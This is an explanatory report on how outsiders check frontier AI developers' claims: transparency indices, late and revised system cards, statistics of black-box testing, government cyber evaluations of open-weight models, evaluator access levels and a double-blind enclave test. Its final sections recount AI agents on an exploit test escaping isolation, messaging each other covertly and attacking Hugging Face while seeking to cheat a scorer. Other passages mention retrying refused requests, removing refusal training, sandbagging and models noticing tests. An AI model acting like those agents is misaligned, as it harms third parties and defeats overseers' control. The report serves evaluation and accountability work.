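Companies also took part less. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The index team had to gather the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic. In 2024, companies could earn points by giving the team information they had never published, and each disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators.

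Some of the decline was real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points. Meta lost 29, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025, according to the paper.

Wan and colleagues' findings on evaluations match the 2025 criticism. They found that companies run an extensive range of tests on their main models but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Concern about such overlap also led OpenAI to build a second exploit test for GPT-6 Astra.

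The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers, so a hospital may find out more about a system it buys than a parent can about one their child uses.

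Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks at what happens after release. It covers 13 providers and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It rates progress on four practices: sharing information about how people use the models, supporting research on their effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The leading providers made significant progress on the first practice and moderate progress on the other three. The rest of the field made only limited progress on reporting incidents. The summary is inconsistent about the rest of the field's progress on sharing usage information, rating it "Limited" in one table and "Moderate" in another.

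Partnership on AI found that the public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of other misuse is unknown. They also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about broader safety concerns. A parent who wants to know how often a chatbot harms teenagers is therefore unlikely to find the answer in public reports. Partnership on AI adds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private channels.

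### Late, missing and revised reports

A good report is of limited use if it arrives after people have begun relying on the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic were much quicker to publish reports for their main releases in 2026.

| Model | Release | Developer's report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
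| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | mid-April 2025 | about three weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | none |
| GPT-5.6 (limited preview) | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | by 11 November 2026 | two days at most |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | none |

Mowshowitz published a review of the Fable 5.2 card two days after the release, so the card was out by then. Prompt reports from two companies don't show that the whole industry now reports on time.

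Even a report published on release day gives outsiders no time to check it before the product reaches the public. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before release but published its summary 15 days after. During those two weeks, customers had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. Developers can publish earlier. Almost four weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model.

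A missing report is harder to notice than a late one, because readers can mistake a closely related model's card for the missing one. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, but a Pro customer who found it could easily have assumed that it did.

Cards also change after publication. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results because it had set up the earlier evaluations incorrectly. A clinician who saved the card on release day would still have the wrong figures. OpenAI also added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, that day. Anyone who relies on a card should read its change log and record the model's version identifier and the date of their copy.

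## Testing a system through its public interface

A system card reports tests that the developer chose, often on a version of the model that customers can't get. Anyone with an account can also test the product directly, by typing requests and judging the answers. Researchers call this black-box access, because the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. Testing this way is inexpensive and usually requires no permission, but it is much better at showing that a system can do something than at showing that it can't.

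### What a success or a failure shows

Suppose a teacher photographs a pupil's fractions homework, and a chatbot finds the mistake and explains it correctly. This one success is enough to show that the deployed system can do the task, as long as the teacher can check the answer and luck can't explain it. On a question with four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so one correct answer proves little. Ten correct answers out of ten are much stronger evidence, since the chance of guessing them all is 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million.

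The tester should also look at how the system reached its answer. A chatbot with web search may have copied the solution from a page, which shows what the product can do but not what the model could do alone. Some systems also reach correct answers by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security firm Irregular tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model succeeded at multistage attacks, but in separate evaluations it violated its instructions. A tester who graded only its final answers would have credited it with skills it had not shown.

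A failure has many more possible explanations. The tester may have been unlucky, triggered a safeguard or phrased the request badly. Even a small change of wording can matter. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gave mathematics problems to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, using a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt, which an ordinary user would have no reason to add.

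### Repeated attempts

Because a model picks its words partly by chance, the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If a system solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a system solves a task 5% of the time, someone who tries the task once will probably conclude that the system can't do it. Ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts give about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

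How much this matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. An attacker can run 50 candidate exploits and keep the one that works, but a patient who asks 50 times about a drug dose has no way to tell which answer is right.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, so a tester should start each one in a new conversation, with the product's memory of earlier chats switched off. Even then, an average can hide differences between tasks. A 5% success rate across 100 tasks could mean that the system has a one-in-twenty chance of solving each task, or that it always solves five of them and never solves the other 95. A tester can distinguish these cases only by repeating the same tasks. After 50 attempts at each task, the first system would have solved about 92 tasks at least once, and the second would still have solved five.

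*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers had the model attack The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. If 10% is its true success rate, a tester who made only one attempt would have had a 90% chance of missing this capability.

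UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that single success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. The success doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended network, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built a path for the attacker to find.

### Error intervals and the rule for zero failures

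Testers often want to know how frequently a system fails, and for that they need an error interval. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions and gets 8 wrong answers. The observed error rate is 8%, but another 100 questions would probably give a different figure. A 95% interval contains the possible true rates that fit the observation reasonably well. A rate p belongs in the interval if it differs from 8% by no more than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100). That margin is about 4 percentage points when p is 4%, and about 7 points when p is 15%, so the interval runs from roughly 4% to 15%.

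If a product gets 8 of 100 test questions wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 25 to one in seven, which are very different levels of reliability. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many questions. For example, 32 errors in 400 questions give a range of about 6% to 11%. Comparing versions is even harder. If the vendor updates the product and it makes 4 errors on the next 100 questions instead of 8, chance could easily explain the improvement.

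Ten trials leave such a wide range of plausible success rates that they allow only rough comparisons. Kimi K3's one success in ten is consistent with any true rate from about 2% to 40%. Two stronger closed models completed The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts, a difference too small to rank one above the other.

A test with no failures also doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 300 trials. If its true rate of harmful answers were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300, so the test can't exclude a rate of about 1%. In general, after n trials with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

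A 1% failure rate is high for a popular product. If 100,000 people a week had the kind of conversation the tester tried, about 1,000 of them would get a harmful answer at that rate. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 trials without a failure, too many to run by hand.

The same rule applies to a capability that never appears in a test. ExploitBench, the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into an attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

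If these 41 flaws are representative, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%. At that rate, someone who used it on 50 similar flaws would have a 97% chance of succeeding with at least one. The result is therefore strong evidence that Kimi K3 is less capable than the leading models, but much weaker evidence that it can't do this at all.

These calculations account only for chance, and they assume the trials resemble the use the tester cares about. A parent who asks a chatbot three hundred polite questions in standard English learns little about how it will respond to a teenager's slang at two in the morning. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, argues in AI 800-3 that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators use an explicit model to analyse their results. An informal tester can at least write down which uses the questions are meant to represent.

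### Safeguards, leaked questions and recognised tests

Repeating a test doesn't help when something other than chance hides the capability. Safeguards are the most common cause, and they can respond more to a request's wording than to its substance. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. It then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working exploits but state no bad intention, and the model never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks unless the request is overtly malicious. A tester who had tried only the openly malicious requests would have learned almost nothing about the model's skill at cyberattacks.

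Repeating a request sometimes gets past a refusal. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, some tasks that it refused. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the institute tried those tasks again a few times. A private person who does this with a commercial product may have their account restricted.

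Leaked test questions can inflate a model's score, because a model trained on the answers may reproduce them without working them out. Amateur testers can avoid this problem by writing their own questions, since questions a teacher wrote last night can't be in the training data of a model that already exists. Turning off any setting that lets the company train on chats helps keep the questions new to later models.

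An account holder also can't easily tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, since most products show at most a summary of its reasoning. Test requests that resemble ordinary use reduce this problem, but no one can be sure that they remove it.

### What CAISI found by testing open-weight models

Professional testers face the same statistical problems but have better tools. The US government's tests are run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in 2026. Much of its published work concerns open-weight models from China, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

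Downloading a model's weights solves several of the problems an account holder faces. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on rented servers, so no company could switch models during the test or filter what passed between the tester and the model. CAISI could also choose the settings. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

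A model's refusal training remains in its downloaded weights. Outsiders can remove it through a technique called abliteration, but CAISI didn't test any models altered in this way. Its scores may therefore understate what a determined attacker could get from the same weights.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. According to UK AISI, the model came out about five months after Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, so the public probably waited no more than a few weeks for the results. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, but NIST (2026) didn't post the summary on its website until 17 July, 31 days after the release.

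The scores below are percentages from the GLM-5.2 assessment. The figure after each ± is the standard error, and an approximate 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of the score.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | not tested | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
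| PortBench (translating programs into other languages; private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |

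The public science and mathematics tests hardly separate the models any more. GLM-5.2's half-point lead over Opus 4.8 on GPQA is well within the margin of error. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 19 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. Leaked questions could explain part of the contrast between these two results, but the tests also differ in difficulty and in the skills they require, so the table can't show how much leaks contribute. GPT-5.5 also has a wide lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though that test is public.

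By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

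To convert scores into a lag in months, CAISI uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that converts any difference into a probability. When θ equals δ, the chance is 50%. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then puts the abilities on a scale where each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

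On this scale, CAISI put V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each with a margin of 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's would be about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. The lag is the time since the best American models were at V4 Pro's current level.

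A single ability score hides differences between subjects, and estimates of how far a model lags behind the leading models depend on which tests are included. CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro lags by eight months gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. UK AISI tested only cybersecurity. It found that V4 Pro was comparable to a model five months older on short tasks, but did worse on a test called The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. The two agencies agree more closely about GLM-5.2. CAISI judged its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months.

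The test setup can also change a score. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the July assessment but 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published later that month. The agencies don't explain the difference. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with GPT-5.5, but it would matter to anyone deciding whether a model had just crossed a threshold.

The joint assessment appeared unusually quickly, on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and before the date by which the company had promised the weights. Testing this early limited UK AISI and CAISI to a few tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5.

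Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its protections. NIST lists a CAISI publication on the model, and other outsiders have tested it. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation on 30 October, eleven weeks after the launch. It found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

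Several institutions can examine the same open-weight model without asking its developer, so outside testing can continue if one of them stops. This is especially useful now that a 2026 order to stop CAISI's publications has made the future of its series uncertain.

### Who tests closed models, and with what access

Most people use closed models, and published scores for these models often come from versions that customers can't buy. The capability scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the table above are examples. CAISI tested both through cloud services with the classifiers and other system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. A subscriber who ran ExploitBench on the public version of GPT-5.5 might get a much lower score, but that wouldn't show that CAISI was wrong.

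In the same assessment, CAISI also tested safeguards, using the configurations available to the public. It found, for example, that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. An outsider with ordinary access could in principle repeat this comparison, though not exactly, because CAISI keeps the questions private.

UK AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models, including closed ones, since 2023. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises the institute's results for GPT-5.5, which was among the strongest models it had tested on a set of 95 short tasks. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete The Last Ones, one of the institute's simulated attacks, from start to finish. By late July, four closed models on public release had completed it.

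UK AISI doesn't always make clear what access it had to the models it tested. For the joint work on Kimi K3, the agencies tested closed American models without their system-level safeguards, which requires the developers' cooperation. In its own comparison of open and closed models, UK AISI doesn't state the terms on which it used the closed ones. It says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its figures may slightly overstate how far they are behind the frontier.

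METR, a Californian non-profit, measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. It has tested released models through their public interfaces, but for METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let it use the model before release and read reasoning that customers don't see.

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index of cyber capability that covers open and closed models. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on this index and matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Readers of such an index should check how the testers obtained each closed model's score, because refusals can lower the score of a public version, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

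Commercial testers mostly measure what a paying customer would get. Vals AI's *GLM 5.2* lists Zhipu AI, the former name of Z.ai, as the provider for its tests and gives the model 65.02% on a combined index, with a margin of 1.42. A company choosing between products may find that score more useful than one from a government server, although the latter is better for judging a model's maximum capability.

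### What testing costs

The computing is often cheap. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* reports that running GLM-5.3 through an index of nine evaluations cost $1,238.50, with the model producing 170 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Vals AI reports $2.08 per test for GLM-5.2. A school district, a hospital or a small newsroom could afford either.

Long tasks cost more to test. UK AISI estimates that one full run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Ten runs with Opus would cost about $850 and still leave a very wide error interval, and a hundred runs would cost about $8,500.

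Cheap models also let attackers afford repeated attempts. One Opus run costs as much as 71 runs of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had a 5% chance of completing some attack on each independent attempt, 71 attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts wouldn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, which may be the case on The Last Ones. UK AISI can't tell from the runs whether models stall because they lack the cyber skill for a particular step or because they lose track of a long plan.

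Expert labour is harder to pay for than computing. Specialists have to design a simulated network, write questions that aren't already public and check whether an apparent success is real. CAISI and UK AISI have staff for this. A newcomer can use public tests such as ExploitBench, though future models may have been trained on them. A parent's main constraint is time. Asking 300 questions at one a minute takes five hours, and even if every answer is fine, the parent can't rule out a failure rate of 1%.

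CAISI tested GPT-5.5 without its system-level safeguards. Ordinary customers cannot buy access to that version at any price, because OpenAI decides who can use it.

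## The access needed to check a developer's determination

A developer that decides who may use its unrestricted models also decides who can check its claims about them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 editorial in the journal *Science*, Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because results from unreleased models and containment experiments mostly stay inside the companies. How much an outsider needs to see depends on what the company has claimed.

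### Matching claims to access

| Developer's claim | Access that would check it | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scores X" | The same version, with the test questions, settings and number of attempts | The model may have trained on the questions |
| "It cannot do Y, even with safeguards removed" | A version without refusal training, classifiers switched off, the model's full reasoning, permission to train it further, and several weeks | A tester with better methods might succeed |
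| "Training showed no warning signs" | Copies of the model saved during training, the training data, and a record of what the developer changed and why | The record may be incomplete |

A paid account is sometimes enough to check a developer's score, but repeating the developer's test confirms only that score. To check the conclusion drawn from it, outsiders have to use their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes this kind of assessment from one in which outsiders only add to the developer's testing capacity.

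A finding that a model has not reached a capability level usually depends on the claim that the model can't do something even without its safeguards. Customers can't check this claim, and evaluators such as SecureBio rely on the developer to provide an unrestricted version.

No test of a finished model can show what happened during its training. A model might have reasoned deceptively halfway through and later learned not to write such reasoning down. To find out, someone would have to examine copies of the model saved during training, or the records of the training run.

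### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an outside evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time.

One classification divides model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box evaluators see only inputs and outputs, but they may have much more access than an ordinary account gives. They may get the model before release, without refusal training, with its classifiers switched off and with its full reasoning visible.

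With grey-box access, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do. The evaluator may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word.

Log-probabilities can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model would give a forbidden three-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A grey-box tester can calculate the chance from a few requests. If the model gives the three words probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2% in turn, the chance of the whole answer is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. This works only for answers that the tester can write down in advance, so it helps less with something like a cyberattack, which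 could succeed in many different forms.

White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect and alter the calculations inside the model. Researchers have used it on open-weight models to find harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging that ordinary questioning missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model.

Developers can also share, in varying detail, information about the training data, the deployed system's settings, their own test results and their safeguards. For internal test results, the minimum is an assurance, such as the one OpenAI gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's. A more useful disclosure describes the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. The fullest includes complete reports and transcripts, so that the evaluator can see whether the model failed a test or the test was badly run.

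Charnock and colleagues take their standard for evaluation time from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra spanned 15 weekdays from first access to final report.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

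| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with safeguards removed | Minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Substantial | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
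| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internal calculations and its classifiers | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. But SecureBio's 15 weekdays of access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates as high-risk, did not meet even AL1. Charnock's team acknowledges that it worked from public information, so companies may give some evaluators better access than the levels assume.

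More of one element doesn't make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with a full description of the training data would still struggle to find a hidden backdoor through questions alone, and an evaluator with only a week can't read thousands of pages of internal reports. AL3 includes details of the training data and full internal test reports, but it doesn't specify a record of what the developer noticed during training and did in response. An evaluator would need that record to check a claim that training showed no warning signs.

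### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what an evaluator receives, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence a reader can have in an auditor's conclusions. The AALs cover the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about one system. A reader can believe that competent outsiders examined that system, and that their conclusions hold if the company's information was accurate. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
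- At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. A reader can begin to trust conclusions about how the company manages those risks, as well as about a single product. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.
- At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted, so a reader would have to make fewer assumptions about the company's honesty. This level is not yet feasible.
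- At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions. A reader would no longer have to trust the company on any important point. This isn't feasible yet either.

Until someone can carry out an AAL-4 audit, a favourable report still depends partly on the company's honesty. A report can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

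### The double-blind test of Gemini

An outside test of a closed model usually requires one side to give up a secret. If evaluators send their questions through the developer's API, the developer can read them, and they may end up in training data. If the developer hands over the weights, it risks losing its most valuable asset. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements did particularly little to protect evaluators' secrets.

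In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a test designed to protect both sides. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how AVERI, an auditing research institute led by Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. In outline, such a test works like this:

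1. One side starts the enclave on a processor that has secret numbers burned into it at the factory. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. Someone who inspects the memory from outside sees only scrambled data.
2. The processor issues a signed report containing a digital fingerprint of each layer of software in the enclave. Both sides compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use, and send nothing unless they match.
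3. Each side submits its code for the other to approve. It can black out sensitive parts, but a program then checks that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. The developer's weights and the evaluator's questions enter the enclave through encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the test, gives the results to whichever side the two have agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

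AVERI used questions that MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers, and its staff did the grading. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The actual test fell short of this design in three ways. First, Gemini's code relies on components that Google keeps secret, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted before the test that it couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list. Second, the enclave's operating system is open source, but an outsider can't rebuild an identical copy to confirm its fingerprint. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the report meant to prove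 what the enclave was running.

That last weakness matters because Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them. That is more reassuring when the cloud provider has no stake in the result. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that the enclave made an accidental leak much less likely but AVERI could not rule out deliberate cheating by Google. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would remove part of the problem.

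The exercise showed the public that such a test is possible, but nobody published Gemini's score. According to a news digest by MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few quantitative ones. Neither the technical report nor Google's announcement explains why the results stayed private. The technology didn't require secrecy, since the two sides can choose who receives the results. They may have seen the exercise as a trial of the method, or thought the sample too small to publish, but those are guesses.

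The questions also measured how Gemini responds to harmful requests, not what it is capable of. Checking a determination about a dangerous capability would require the developer to put a version without safeguards into the enclave. The enclave would probably also have to be much larger, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues have not yet tried the method on linked machines.

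Even so, the trial was a clear advance on the previous one, in which neither side had a real secret to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in 2024 Anthropic and the UK institute tried an earlier version of the software with GPT-2, an old public model, and questions from a public dataset.

### The Hugging Face investigation

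In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they were given software flaws and had to turn them into working attacks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a system OpenAI used to supply them with software, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents' tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents had been looking for a general way to cheat the automatic scorer.

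The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the break-in. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Holz writes that people outside the labs had no way to discover, reproduce or verify such incidents. That is slightly too strong here, since Hugging Face noticed the break-in, although it couldn't see the agents' reasoning.

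OpenAI let three outside investigators examine transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 285 transcripts for the first two. After they told OpenAI that this set was incomplete, it gave them a larger one for the third visit, which brought the total to about 1,300.

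The investigators checked whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although most of the transcripts were missing a small part.

This access changed the explanation of the attack. According to early reports, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. After reading the agents' reasoning and messages, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. Hugging Face had traced about 17,600 automated actions in its own analysis, but a log of actions can't reliably show what an agent was trying to achieve.

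METR had already set out the access that a full investigation would need. It received only part of it:

| What METR says a full investigation needs | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model that carried out most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
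| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work, expects that others remain, and can't rule out that the model deliberately misled it.

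OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

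The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The question about training turned out to be especially important because, as MINT Research reports, OpenAI's own account, published the same day, described rising rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the main model and stated that the behaviour was "subsequently reinforced". OpenAI thus acknowledges warning signs in training, but METR could not check when they appeared or what the company did about them.

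OpenAI chose to let METR in. Platformer points out that nothing required the company to make so much detail public.

### Assessing the training run

Seven weeks before METR's report, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposed a way for outsiders to examine training. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deception, is worried about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developer.

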